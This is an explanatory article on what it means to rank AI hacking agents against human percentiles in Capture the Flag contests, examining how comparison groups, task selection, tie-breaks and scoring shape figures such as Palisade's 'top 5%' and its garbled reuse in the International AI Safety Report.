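# What it means to rank an AI against human expert percentiles in hacking

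## What does it mean to place an AI at a percentile of human hackers?

An AI system's human percentile in hacking is the share of a group of people or teams, called the reference population, that scored below the system on a set of computer security tasks. Developers, researchers and government bodies use these figures as shorthand, saying, for example, that an AI finished in the "top 5%" of a contest or did better than 90% of the humans. Many of the figures come from contests originally created for humans, for sport, teaching and recruitment, which AI systems entered later.

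### The contests

The usual contest is a Capture the Flag event, or CTF, in which competitors solve security puzzles, each of which reveals a secret string of text called the flag. A well-known CTF has run at the DEF CON security conference since 1996. *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a study for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, drew statistics from 879 public events.

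Most CTFs follow the Jeopardy format, a fixed board of separate puzzles, each worth points. The organisers write the puzzles for each contest, and teams can attempt them in almost any order. Common subjects are cryptography, web applications, forensics (recovering information from unfamiliar data) and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). A team that finds a flag submits it to a scoring system, which checks the string automatically. CTFd's *Cyber Security Competitions*, an introduction by a maker of contest software, gives the usual length as about 72 hours.

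A team's score is the sum of its points, but organisers set the points for each puzzle in different ways. Some fix them in advance based on expected difficulty. Others lower them over time, or give a bonus to the first team that solves the puzzle. Many recalculate them from the number of teams that have solved the puzzle by the end, so a team's total can fall as other teams solve the same puzzles.

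In the less common attack-defence format, every team runs the same vulnerable server software. Teams attack one another's servers while repairing their own, and they earn points for capturing flags and keeping their services running.

Janse van Rensburg and Baker consider Jeopardy events more game-like than other formats and less representative of real security work, though they think a careful choice of puzzles can largely make up for this. In a Jeopardy puzzle, somebody has planted a solution and nobody is watching for intruders. A penetration test, an authorised attempt to find and exploit weaknesses in an organisation's systems, differs greatly. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), from the US standards agency NIST, describes testers who mimic real attackers, often on live systems and data, under rules that management has approved in advance. They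 usually look for several weaknesses that together give more access than any one of them would. The test can also show whether the defenders notice the attack.

A cyber range lies somewhere between the two. It is a simulated network for practising or testing attacks and defence. NIST stresses in its glossary entry *cyber range* that it offers realistic exercises in a safe environment. A range can require a long chain of steps across many machines, as a penetration test does, without putting a working business at risk.

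### Model, agent and harness

The competitor in these events is always an agent, which combines an AI model with a harness (also called a scaffold) and acts over many steps towards a goal. The model is a trained system that takes in text and produces text, and on its own it cannot open a file or submit a flag. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results. Usage of "harness" and "scaffold" is not settled, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) grew out of practitioners' confusion over the two words.

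The AI developer Anthropic explains in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together. A model's reported rank among hackers is therefore the rank of one particular agent built on that model. The choice of agent can make a large difference. On InterCode-CTF, a collection of puzzles for testing AI, reported success rose from at most 40% to 92% after five weeks of elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance on a task. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, cite that jump as a reason to distrust any single team's estimate of what a model can do.

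### From a scoreboard to a percentile

The percentile rank of a competitor is the share of the reference population that scored below it. Ties complicate this, and the standard remedy is to count half of them:

Percentile rank = 100 × (B + T/2) / N

Here B is the number of people or teams in the reference population that scored lower than the competitor, T is the number that scored the same, and N is the size of the population. T includes the competitor only if it belongs to the population, so it does not include an AI ranked against humans.

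The following scoreboard is invented. Ten human teams and one AI agent have 48 hours to solve ten puzzles of equal value, and the organisers break ties by speed.

| Place | Team | Puzzles solved | Hour of last flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Team A | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | Team B | 9 | 41 |
| 3 | Team C | 8 | 36 |
| 4 | AI agent | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | Team D | 7 | 29 |
| 6 | Team E | 7 | 44 |
| 7 | Team F | 6 | 40 |
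| 8 | Team G | 5 | 33 |
| 9 | Team H | 4 | 47 |
| 10 | Team I | 2 | 12 |
| 11 | Team J | 0 | – |

Five human teams solved fewer puzzles than the AI and two solved the same number. The percentile rank counts each tied team as half, so the AI's rank is 100 × (5 + 1) / 10 = 60. Counting only the teams that solved fewer would give 50, and counting the tied teams as beaten would give 70.

Contest reports more often give a "top x%" figure, which is simpler to calculate. It is the place divided by the size of the field. The invented AI came 4th of 11, which makes it "top 36%". Petrov and Volkov, of the research group Palisade Research, calculated their "top-5%" in the same way, from an agent that placed 20th among the 403 teams registered for the AI vs. Humans contest (20/403 = 4.96%). The two kinds of figure can differ slightly. "Top 36%" leaves 64% of the field behind the AI, not 60%, because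 the leaderboard used speed to break ties and counted the AI as part of the field.

A finishing place can be converted to a percentile only if the number of entrants is known. At the South Korean contest Codegate 2026, an AI entrant finished 18th in the general division of the final. *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026) describes this as a disappointing result. Eighteenth place would be in the top 5% of 400 entrants but close to last among 20.

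### Relative scores and absolute ones

Specialists in educational testing distinguish norm-referenced scores, such as percentiles, which compare a person's performance with other people's, from criterion-referenced scores, which show which defined tasks a person can do. A driving test is criterion-referenced because candidates pass by performing the manoeuvres, regardless of how others drive. A score of seven puzzles out of ten is not fully criterion-referenced, because it doesn't show which seven were solved or what skills they represent. "Solves introductory cryptography puzzles but no advanced web ones" would come closer.

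Results on cyber ranges often take this second form. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest range the UK's AI Security Institute had built. The result was informative without any human having attempted the same range.

An AI's percentile depends on the humans it is compared with, so it can change even when the AI's performance does not. In the invented contest, the AI solves seven puzzles and has a percentile rank of 60. If ten beginners also register and solve nothing, the AI has 15 teams below it and two level with it in a population of 20, and the same seven puzzles give it a percentile rank of 80. If only the five strongest human teams turn up instead, no team is below the AI and two are level with it, so its percentile rank falls to 20.

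The AI's rank can also change when the other teams' results stay the same. If someone had switched the AI on 43 hours late, it would have found its seventh flag at hour 45, behind Teams D and E, and come 6th of 11, or "top 55%". Anthropic entered its model Claude in seven security competitions during 2025, and in one of them, AI vs. Humans, the researcher responsible was moving house and started the agent 32 minutes late. By Anthropic's count of the teams, Claude finished 30th of 161, or "top 19%". The company calculated that Claude would have finished 22nd, or "top 14%", if it had started on time.

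Equal steps in percentile also don't represent equal steps in ability. On the invented scoreboard, an AI that improved from solving two puzzles to four would rise from the 15th percentile to the 25th. Improving from six to eight would move it from the 45th to the 75th, only because more teams scored in that range.

### Why people use percentiles anyway

A percentile is appealing because it is easy to grasp. An outsider can learn very little from a score of nineteen puzzles out of twenty, since the puzzles may have been trivial. The human results show how hard they were. Petrov and Volkov go further, claiming that head-to-head contests give "a more interpretable and policy-relevant signal than traditional benchmark scores". Anthropic had similar reasons for entering Claude in public competitions, where it faced people ranging from high-school teams to professional researchers, on new puzzles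 whose answers could not have been in its training data.

A percentile could also help sell a product. Petrov and Volkov expected start-ups that build AI hacking tools to want to advertise the share of humans their tools had beaten. They invited nine start-ups and none accepted, although another volunteered.

The claim about interpretability seems right, but only if the reader knows who the humans were. A legislator who hears "top 5% of hackers" may well picture professionals, although the contests behind such figures are often open to anyone who registers.

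### The "Levels of AGI" scale

Human percentiles are also used outside hacking. The most influential general scheme comes from *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the "Levels of AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means roughly an AI that can do most of what people can do, and the paper replaces that single threshold with a series of levels. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at least the 90th and "Exceptional" (earlier "Virtuoso") at least the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper separately classifies systems as narrow or general, and a general system has to reach its level on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues meant the levels to help people assess risk as well as track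 progress.

Morris and colleagues compare a system only with "skilled adults", meaning people who have the skill in question. A test of English writing, for example, would compare it with adults who are literate and fluent in English. It is hard to decide who counts as skilled in hacking. Team J on the invented scoreboard solved nothing, so perhaps it should be excluded, which would lower the AI's percentile rank from 60 to 56. But a score of zero doesn't show whether a team lacked the skill or signed up and never came back.

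Even the paper that introduced the scale does not always restrict the comparison to people who have the skill. It rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" because the generator makes better pictures than most people can draw, but most people cannot draw. Under the paper's own rule, DALL-E 2 should have been compared with people who can, and it is not obvious that it would have beaten nine in ten of them.

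*From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses the scheme's "Competent" level as its working definition of human-level AI. Critics mostly ask for more detail. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the choice between only "narrow" and "general" and propose five grades of breadth. Morris and colleagues offer no benchmark and leave open which tasks should count and how many a system must master.

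### Four choices behind every figure

An AI's percentile among human hackers in a particular contest or test can change with the people it is compared against, the tasks and the scoring. The people may be everyone who registered, everyone who solved something, or working professionals. The tasks may be beginners' puzzles or a defended network. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that, in benchmarks run by the training company Hack The Box, teams working with AI solved challenges faster while the best human team solved more of them, so ranking by speed and ranking by total would favour different sides.

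They also have to choose the conditions, including the time limit, the harness, how much human help the agent receives and which tools the humans may use. Morris and colleagues treat the choice of tools as an open question and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. They point out that it would make little sense to judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has no modern safety aids, since few people now drive that way.

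## Which humans is the AI compared with?

Most published figures compare the AI with the teams that registered for one particular contest, and teams can register without playing. In the three open contests behind the best-known figures, between 49% and 61% of registered teams solved no puzzles, so an AI's percentile depends heavily on whether the people reporting it count those teams.

### Registered teams and active teams

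AI vs. Humans, a hacking contest that Palisade Research ran with Hack The Box in March 2025, had 403 registered teams. Only 158 were active, meaning they solved at least one of the 20 puzzles, and six of those were AI teams. The best agent was CAI (Cybersecurity AI), entered by a start-up that builds hacking tools. It came 20th, which is in the "top 5%" of registered teams but only the top 13% of active ones. Petrov and Volkov give both figures in their results but only the top 5% in their abstract.

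The 245 teams that solved nothing raise everyone else's percentile. A team needed only one flag to be ahead of 61% of the field. An AI that solved nothing in the 48 hours would have tied with those 245 teams, and because the usual formula counts ties as half, its percentile rank among the registered teams would have been 30.

Later that month CAI entered Cyber Apocalypse, an annual Hack The Box contest that attracts far more people. It solved 20 of the 62 challenges and came 859th, which put it in roughly the top 11% of the 8,129 registered human teams, or the top 22% of the 3,994 active ones. *Cybersecurity AI* (Veas Chavez, del Mundo de Torres and Turiel, 2025), a later paper by CAI's developers, describes the agent as "consistently outperforming thousands of human teams". About 7,270 teams finished behind it in Cyber Apocalypse, but about 4,135 of those had solved nothing.

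Weak results gain even more from a large register. Palisade's own React&Plan agent solved two of the 62 challenges and came 3,199th, which put it in the top 40% of registered teams. Among the active teams it was in the bottom fifth. (Palisade had not built its harness to deal with external machines, and about two thirds of the challenges required that.)

The third contest is the 2025 qualifying round of ASIS CTF, in which Palisade entered OpenAI's GPT-5. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that the model came 25th, ahead of about 93% of the 368 active teams, or about 97% of the 715 registered teams. The table shows each agent's place divided by each of these two counts.

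| Contest | Agent | Place | Registered teams | Active teams | Top x% of registered | Top x% of active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | CAI | 20 | 403 | 158 | 5.0% | 12.7% |
| Cyber Apocalypse | CAI | 859 | 8,129 | 3,994 | 10.6% | 21.5% |
| Cyber Apocalypse | React&Plan | 3,199 | 8,129 | 3,994 | 39.4% | 80.1% |
| ASIS qualifier | GPT-5 | 25 | 715 | 368 | 3.5% | 6.8% |

There is a good case for leaving out the teams that solved nothing, because many of them probably never opened a puzzle. AI vs. Humans had the largest share of such teams, 61%, although its puzzles were easy enough for four of the seven agents to solve 19 out of 20. ASIS, one of the year's highest-rated events, had 49%. If most of these teams had tried and failed, the hardest contest would probably have had the largest share. This is only suggestive, since ASIS presumably also attracts stronger teams.

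But some of the teams with no flags must have tried, and leaving them out makes the field look stronger than it was. The two percentages are probably best read as the ends of a range, which for CAI in AI vs. Humans runs from the top 5% to the top 13%.

Palisade counted registered teams for its headline figure in AI vs. Humans, but only active teams for its headline figure on GPT-5 six months later. GPT-5 placed higher than CAI if either count is used for both, and it did so in a more prestigious contest. But the headline figures put CAI ahead of 95% of the field in May and GPT-5 ahead of only 93% in November, which might lead readers to conclude that progress had stalled.

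The same problem affects comparisons between companies. Anthropic's "top 19%" for Claude in AI vs. Humans looks far weaker than CAI's "top 5%" in the same event largely because the two percentages use different team counts. Anthropic divided Claude's 30th place by 161 teams, which must be roughly the active ones. Divided by 403, 30th place is in the top 7%. CAI's developers also use a third count, 163 teams, and give their own agent's place as 21st, not 20th. These small discrepancies hardly matter, since 21st of 163 and 20th of 158 are both in the top 13%.

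The choice of comparison group can also change an AI's level on the "Levels of AGI" scale. In AI vs. Humans, CAI was ahead of about 95% of the registered teams, which would make it an "Expert" at that contest's puzzles, but it was ahead of only 87.5% of the active human teams (133 of 152), which would make it "Competent".

### A field of finalists

An AI entrant came 18th in the general division of the Codegate 2026 final. Nearly all the human teams in the final had already beaten a large field to get there. The rules on CTFtime, a website that lists and ranks hacking contests, provide for 20 finalist teams: 19 from an online preliminary round, plus the previous year's champion. *88개국 3333명 참가 '코드게이트 2026' 성료…韓 2·3위 차지* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, confirms that 20 teams from eight countries took part. The university KAIST developed the AI with the Codegate Security Forum, and it competed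 as an invited player.

The AI was therefore apparently the 21st entrant, and it finished 18th, ahead of three human teams. That gives it a percentile rank of 15 among the human finalists, or places it in the "top 86%" of all entrants.

The CTFtime scoreboard for the preliminary round lists 388 teams, all of which had scored. If the finalists were the 20 strongest of those teams, and the AI really was slightly better than the weakest three finalists, it would have come about 18th in the preliminary round, or "top 5%". This assumption is generous to the AI, which did not earn a place through the preliminary round. 유 called 18th place at Codegate disappointing, while Palisade called the results of the AI teams in its own contests outstanding, but the two performances may be closer than those words suggest.

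Strong teams' rankings also vary a lot from one event to the next. The teams that came first, second and third in the Codegate final had come 2nd, 12th and 17th in the preliminary round. The conditions differed, though, as a team could have any number of members in the preliminary round (the organisers recommended at most ten) but only four in the final, all in the room.

With only 21 entrants in the final, one place is worth about five percentile points, and a rank can drop sharply within hours. *"KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경"* (김, 2026) reported the same AI in 7th place, within the top third, during the first day of the final, with the order changing often. GPT-5 also ranked higher early in the ASIS contest, holding a top-three position for a third of it before finishing 25th.

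A percentile based on active teams leaves out an AI that solves nothing, which can happen in very hard contests. In April 2025 Anthropic entered Claude in PlaidCTF and the qualifier for the DEF CON contest, both of which attract very strong teams. Claude had placed in the top 3% of a contest for high-school students, but it solved nothing in either of these. Anthropic reported these failures alongside the successes. If a developer published only the contests in which its AI had a rank, the AI's average percentile would look better than its full record.

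### Who enters, and how hard they try

Both contests in Palisade's first study were open to the public, and Petrov and Volkov say the entrants ranged "from casuals to professional CTF players". The best human teams in AI vs. Humans matched the speed of the AI agents. When Palisade asked how, the teams credited their long experience with the standard techniques. One player belonged to a couple of internationally ranked teams.

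But those strong teams have little effect on the percentile. CAI's "top 5%" depends on how many teams finished below it, and in an open contest most of those are casual players or teams that never showed up. The 19 human teams that finished above CAI are better evidence of how it compares with professionals, but the percentile reflects only how many of them there were.

The field at ASIS was probably stronger. GPT-5 finished directly between two famous teams, then ranked third and seventh in the world, a result Reworr and colleagues emphasize in their abstract. But a world ranking reflects results over many events, and a team that is third in the world and 24th in a qualifying round may have been short of players, had little reason to push for a higher place, or had a bad weekend. Finishing next to that team once is weak evidence that GPT-5 is equally good.

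Similar percentiles can come from fields of different strength. GPT-5 also came 49th of 474 teams at CorCTF and 43rd of 518 at the snakeCTF qualifier, so it was ahead of 93%, 90% and 92% of the field in its three contests. CTFtime weights events by their standing, and the weights of these three were about 96, 82 and 37. Reworr and colleagues describe snakeCTF as a test run at a low-stakes event. If its field was weaker, as the weight suggests, GPT-5's 92% there was a lesser achievement than its 90% at CorCTF.

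Effort is harder to judge than skill, because nobody recorded how long the human teams worked. A human team that lost interest after an evening counts as one team beaten, the same as a team that worked through both nights. More is known about the AI teams. Palisade offered them bounties to encourage effort. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their harness, while another entrant, "imperturbable", spent 17 hours designing an agent that also solved 19 of the 20 puzzles and came 33rd.

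"Top 5%" also compares the best of seven AI agents with the whole range of human teams. The median agent, imperturbable's, placed 33rd, which is in the top 8% of registered teams or the top 21% of active ones. The best agent is the right one to look at to learn what AI can do when a motivated group gets the most out of it. But the human equivalent would be the best human team, and in AI vs. Humans several human teams finished ahead of every AI.

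### From teams to people

A contest ranks teams, but many claims based on its results are about individuals. Cyber Apocalypse had 18,369 players on 8,129 teams, an average of 2.3 per team. Some teams will have been one person, while others were large clubs. Petrov and Volkov nevertheless conclude that the best AI there "outperforms 90% humans".

The share of teams an AI beats can be very different from the share of people it beats. In a hypothetical contest with ten human teams, the best two teams have ten members each and the other eight have one member each. An AI that finishes third, behind the two large teams, beats 80% of the teams but only 29% of the people (8 of 28).

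The 29% would also be misleading. Some of the 20 players in the two winning teams might have done worse than the AI if they had competed alone, since a team can divide the puzzles among its specialists. For the same reason, beating a team of four is usually harder than beating each of its members separately. There is no simple way to convert a team ranking into an individual one, so the accurate statement is that the AI finished ahead of a certain share of teams of various sizes.

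### From people to experts

Reworr and colleagues describe one result in three ways. Their table ranks GPT-5 25th of 368 teams. The abstract says the model outperformed "93% of humans", and the first sentence of the introduction says "93% of human experts". The 368 teams are those that solved at least one puzzle, so the introduction counts anyone whose team solved even one puzzle as an expert.

In defence of the wording, many of the players were probably experts by any reasonable definition. ASIS is a difficult event that attracts some of the best teams in the world, and a single flag there may take real skill. But GPT-5 beat the bottom 93% of the table, and the experts would have been concentrated near the top.

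The security company Tenzai made a larger claim in 2026, announcing that its AI hacker had outperformed more than 99% of the human participants on six CTF platforms. These included pwnable.tw, dreamhack.io and Agent Breaker, which covers the security of AI agents. Tenzai's chief executive, Pavel Gurvich, said that the agent did better than "roughly 99% of people who participate in these competitions". In his next sentence, he called these participants "more than 125,000 human experts".

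The announcement doesn't show that the 125,000 people were experts. It describes large competitions with tens of thousands of participants and progressively harder challenges, and says that experienced researchers typically take the top places. That may well be true, but such platforms also attract people who try the first few puzzles and stop. The announcement also gives no separate count for each platform. If the 125,000 is a sum over the six platforms, anyone with an account on two of them is counted twice.

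Tenzai says that mainly individuals use these platforms, so its figure is better than results from team contests for comparing an AI with individual people. The company also points out that many of the competitions restrict access to published solutions, which makes it less likely that its AI had seen the answers in training.

Gurvich himself cautioned that a small group of exceptional hackers still outperforms current AI systems. If 125,000 people are 99% of the participants, the remaining 1% is more than 1,200 people, so the group may not be so small. A bank or government trying to work out how the AI would fare against skilled attackers or defenders would most want to compare it with these people.

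The press made a stronger claim than the company. OODA Loop's *This Startup's AI Beat 99% Of Humans In Six Elite Hacking Competitions* says that "more than 100,000 seasoned cybersecurity pros" compete every year. It also gives 125,000 as the total number of competitors, whereas Gurvich had given it as the number beaten. The announcement called these people participants, the chief executive called them experts, and the press called them seasoned professionals, though no one had published any new information about who they were.

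### The "top 5%" in the International AI Safety Report

The figure from AI vs. Humans has also reached governments, in a garbled form. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) prepared *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of AI risks for policymakers, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Its section on cyberattacks opens with a box of key information, which states that an AI agent found 77% of the flaws in real software at "one premier cyber competition" and that this result put it in "the top 5% of over 400 (mostly human) teams".

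The sentence joins the results of two different contests. The 77% comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, as Bengio and colleagues say later in the section. Competitors built AI systems that searched real software for vulnerabilities, most importantly ones the organisers had planted. All seven entries in the final, held at the DEF CON conference in 2025, were autonomous systems, so there were no human teams for an AI to outrank. Even first place among seven would be only the top 14%.

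The rank very likely comes from the AI vs. Humans contest, which had 403 registered teams, nearly all of them human. Palisade placed the best AI agent, CAI, in the top 5%. The sentence in the box has no reference, but both numbers match, and Bengio and colleagues cite Petrov and Volkov's paper on the contest elsewhere in the same section. CAI earned that rank on 20 puzzles in cryptography and reverse engineering. The contest didn't measure what share of the vulnerabilities in real software an AI could find.

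The box's second mistake, which the main text repeats, is to credit a single AI system with the 77%. The ACTION AI Institute, whose research supported one of the finalists, announced that the seven systems had found that share collectively. The institute had no motive to play down its own team's result, so its version is more credible. On that account, no single system can have found more than 77%, and each probably found less.

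No agent beat hundreds of human teams by finding three quarters of the flaws in real software, but a reader of the box will think one did. Anyone who tries to check the claim by looking up the 77% will find DARPA's contest and may well assume the rank came from it too. The box also drops the word "registered" and the qualification that 245 of the "over 400" teams solved nothing.

The next section of the same document mentions a model that outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. That figure compares the model with specialists, whereas the hacking figure compares an agent with everyone who registered. A policymaker reading quickly could miss this difference because the two figures look alike.

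### The bar exam precedent

An earlier dispute of this kind concerned the bar exam. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had scored 298 out of 400, around the 90th percentile, on the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing test for lawyers that many US states use. This became one of the best-known claims about the model.

*Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Eric Martínez, 2024) found that GPT-4's score of 298 is close to the 90th percentile under approximate conversions from the February sittings of the exam in Illinois. Many February candidates failed in July and are trying again, and they score considerably lower than candidates in general. The same score is below the 69th percentile in data from a recent July sitting. Martínez estimated that it was at about the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates and about the 48th among those who passed.

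GPT-4's score is the same in all four comparisons, so the drop from the 90th percentile to the 48th comes entirely from changing the humans it is compared with. Martínez also criticised the marking of the model's essays, but that is a problem with the score itself and would remain whichever candidates were used for comparison.

An AI's percentile can vary more with the choice of comparison group in hacking contests than in bar exams. Nearly everyone who sits a bar exam has studied law for years and has a career depending on the result, so even the weakest comparison group in Martínez's analysis was trained and trying. People who enter an open CTF may be untrained or make little effort. But errors in hacking percentiles are easier to correct, because CTFtime publishes scoreboards and Palisade has released the performance data from AI vs. Humans. A sceptical reader can often recalculate a rank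 with a different set of teams, as Martínez did with the bar exam.

### Choosing the humans in advance

*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules for comparing AI models with humans. It reviews 115 human baselines, the measurements of human performance used in these comparisons, and concludes that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to reliably measure differences between human and AI performance.

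Researchers comparing an AI with humans should first specify which humans they are interested in, then choose a suitable way of sampling them and test enough of them. They should give the people and the models the same tasks, score them the same way, and account for how much effort the people made. A published comparison should explain who the people were and how uncertain the result is.

Open contests do well on some of these points. Humans and AI attempt the same puzzles under the same scoring system, and contests attract far more participants than laboratory studies, where recruiting even a few dozen security professionals is expensive. But contests sample the population poorly because entrants select themselves. Having 8,129 teams instead of 400 makes the percentile more precise, but it still ranks the AI only against teams that chose to enter.

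One possible remedy is to compare the AI only with the better teams. Petrov and Volkov do something similar in an appendix on solving times, where they use a team's leaderboard position to measure its expertise and repeat their estimate for different shares of the top teams. This method is flawed for percentiles because the top teams are by definition the ones that were hardest to beat in that contest, so an AI's rank among them will be low almost automatically. Martínez's comparison with the candidates who passed has the same weakness, since it removes everyone with a low score. Counting only active teams also has this weakness, but to a lesser degree.

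Using evidence from outside the contest to choose the comparison group avoids the problem. An organiser could announce beforehand that it will rank the AI among, for example, teams that finished in the top 100 of the previous year's world ranking, or players who work full time as penetration testers. Some of them would play badly or not turn up, and the report could show how many. The group would be much smaller than 403 teams, which would make the percentile less precise, but readers would know which humans the AI was compared with.

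## How do the choice of tasks and the scoring shape the rank?

An AI's rank depends on which tasks the organisers chose and how they scored them. Palisade Research entered Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in two Hack The Box contests a week apart. The agent came 21st of 403 registered teams in AI vs. Humans and 2,496th of 8,129 in Cyber Apocalypse. The opponents changed, but so did the puzzles. Claude Code solved 19 of 20 in AI vs. Humans and 5 of 62 in Cyber Apocalypse.

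### Twenty puzzles of two kinds

The puzzles in a contest are a sample, just as the teams are. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, for language models. It treats the tasks in each benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. We can generalize from a score to the larger set only if the sample represents it. The paper gives the example of a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. The examiners pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on the exam doesn't predict how well it will handle large numbers. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 12% took all their tasks from whatever data was easiest to get, and another 27% took some of them that way.

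AI vs. Humans had a narrow sample of tasks by design. Petrov and Volkov wanted to make it as easy as possible for AI teams to take part, so they used only cryptography and reverse engineering puzzles that a competitor could solve entirely on its own computer. The CTFtime listing gives the difficulty as "Very Easy to Medium". Palisade set the difficulty by testing its own React&Plan agent on older puzzles of a similar style, aiming for a contest in which the AI would solve about half. React&Plan solved 14 of the 20 puzzles in the contest.

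These were sensible choices for a first event, and using an AI to set the difficulty did not by itself favour the AI teams. But the contest probably helped them by leaving out puzzles that need an outside machine, which Palisade's agents later handled badly, and hard puzzles like those at PlaidCTF, where Claude scored nothing a few weeks later. CAI's "top 5%" is a rank in easy-to-medium cryptography and reverse engineering.

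### One puzzle and the clock

Hack The Box, which co-organised the contest, reports in *AI vs Human* (2025) that 19 human teams solved all 20 puzzles. CAI solved 19 and came 20th, the highest possible rank for a team with 19. No AI team solved the last puzzle. Anthropic reports that only about 14% of the participating human teams solved it, the lowest rate for any puzzle in the contest.

That single puzzle had a large effect on CAI's rank. Veas Chavez and colleagues say that CAI had captured all 19 of its flags and was in sixth place when they paused it after three hours. It ended up in the top 13% of active teams. If the organisers had left out the last puzzle, CAI would have solved everything and probably finished about sixth, in the top 4%.

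Speed decided the order among teams that solved 19 puzzles. Four of the agents in Palisade's table solved 19 and came 20th, 21st, 30th and 33rd, so every team from 20th to 33rd must have solved 19. The next agent solved 18 and came 34th. (Hack The Box counts a fifth AI team with 19, which Palisade's table doesn't list.) Hack The Box breaks ties in favor of the team that solves its final challenge first, according to its help page *What is a CTF?*. The contest software CTFd also breaks ties by time.

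Those four agents had solved the same number of puzzles, but breaking ties by time placed them anywhere from the top 13% to the top 21% of active teams. If the fourteen tied teams had shared their average place, 26.5, each would have been in the top 17%.

Speed is worth measuring because a fast attacker leaves defenders less time to react, but the time of a team's last flag is a crude measure of it. A team that solves 18 puzzles in an hour and the 19th the next morning ranks below one that works slowly through the night and finishes all 19 shortly before it. The start time also matters. Claude came fourth of the eight AI teams and, by Anthropic's calculation, would have come first without its late start. Anthropic also ran several copies of Claude at once on different puzzles, and thinks that one copy for each puzzle might have been faster still. A developer can therefore improve its place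 in a tie by paying to run more copies.

### The ceiling effect

When competitors solve nearly everything on a test, it can no longer measure how much better one is than another. This is called the ceiling effect. In AI vs. Humans, 33 teams, about a fifth of those active, solved 19 or 20 of the 20 puzzles.

A ceiling on scores can make an important difference between agents hard to see. Suppose that agent X solves 99% of puzzles of a certain kind and agent Y solves 97%. Y fails three times as often, which could matter a great deal to someone relying on it. But in a contest with 20 such puzzles, X solves 19.8 on average and Y solves 19.4, and Y gets a perfect score 54% of the time (0.97^20). X would finish ahead in only about four in ten contests, Y would finish ahead in about one in ten, and they would tie in about half.

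The ceiling also means that an AI far better than any human could only have tied with the nineteen teams that had 20 flags, and the tie-break would have decided its place among them. Veas Chavez and colleagues acknowledge the problem, although their own agent benefited from the tie-break. They describe timing as the "primary differentiator" among the AI teams, whose scores were close together.

### A broader board

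Cyber Apocalypse had 62 challenges across a much wider range of topics. A partial list on CTFtime includes web applications, cryptography, forensics, blockchain, coding and the security of AI systems. The table compares the three agents that Petrov and Volkov list in both contests.

| Agent | Contest | Solved | Share solved | Top x% of registered | Top x% of active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | AI vs. Humans | 19 of 20 | 95% | 5.0% | 12.7% |
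| CAI | Cyber Apocalypse | 20 of 62 | 32% | 10.6% | 21.5% |
| Claude Code | AI vs. Humans | 19 of 20 | 95% | 5.2% | 13.3% |
| Claude Code | Cyber Apocalypse | 5 of 62 | 8% | 30.7% | 62.5% |
| React&Plan | AI vs. Humans | 14 of 20 | 70% | 16.4% | 41.8% |
| React&Plan | Cyber Apocalypse | 2 of 62 | 3% | 39.4% | 80.1% |

CAI placed in roughly the top 5% of registered teams in one competition and the top 10% in another, but it solved almost all the challenges in the first and only a third in the second, which had more challenges, leaving 42 unsolved. The percentiles don't show this difference because most human teams also solved little of the second competition, so a third was enough for a high place.

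CAI's developers would object that they ran it for only three hours of an event that lasted days. It was 22nd at that point, then fell to 859th as other teams kept playing. (Veas Chavez and colleagues give its result as 30 of 77 flags, because some challenges contained more than one.) Neither rank is a fair measure, because many human teams had probably not started by the three-hour mark, and by the end they had worked much longer than the agent.

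More time might not have helped CAI much. Anthropic entered Claude in an invitation-only contest that Airbnb ran for about 180 teams from technology companies. Claude solved 13 of the 30 challenges in the first hour, which put it in fourth place, but it solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th. An agent that quickly finds the flags that are easy for it will rank highest early in a contest.

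Claude Code's drop is partly due to Palisade's harness, which was not built for external machines, but that can't be the whole reason. About 21 of the 62 challenges needed no external machine. Even if all five of Claude Code's solves were among these, it solved only about a quarter of them, compared with 95% a week earlier. These challenges must have been harder for it or less familiar.

The rank of 2,496th is correct for that agent, since an agent that can't deal with other machines is a poor hacker. But the harness probably makes the rank much too low for the underlying model.

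### Does a contest measure hacking ability?

This issue is called construct validity, which means how well a test measures the ability it claims to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality that nobody can observe directly. Bean and colleagues break it into several parts, including whether the tasks cover every important aspect of the ability and whether the score predicts performance in real settings. A consistent score does not show that a test is valid. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, points out that a benchmark can give the same result every time while leaving out much of the ability in question.

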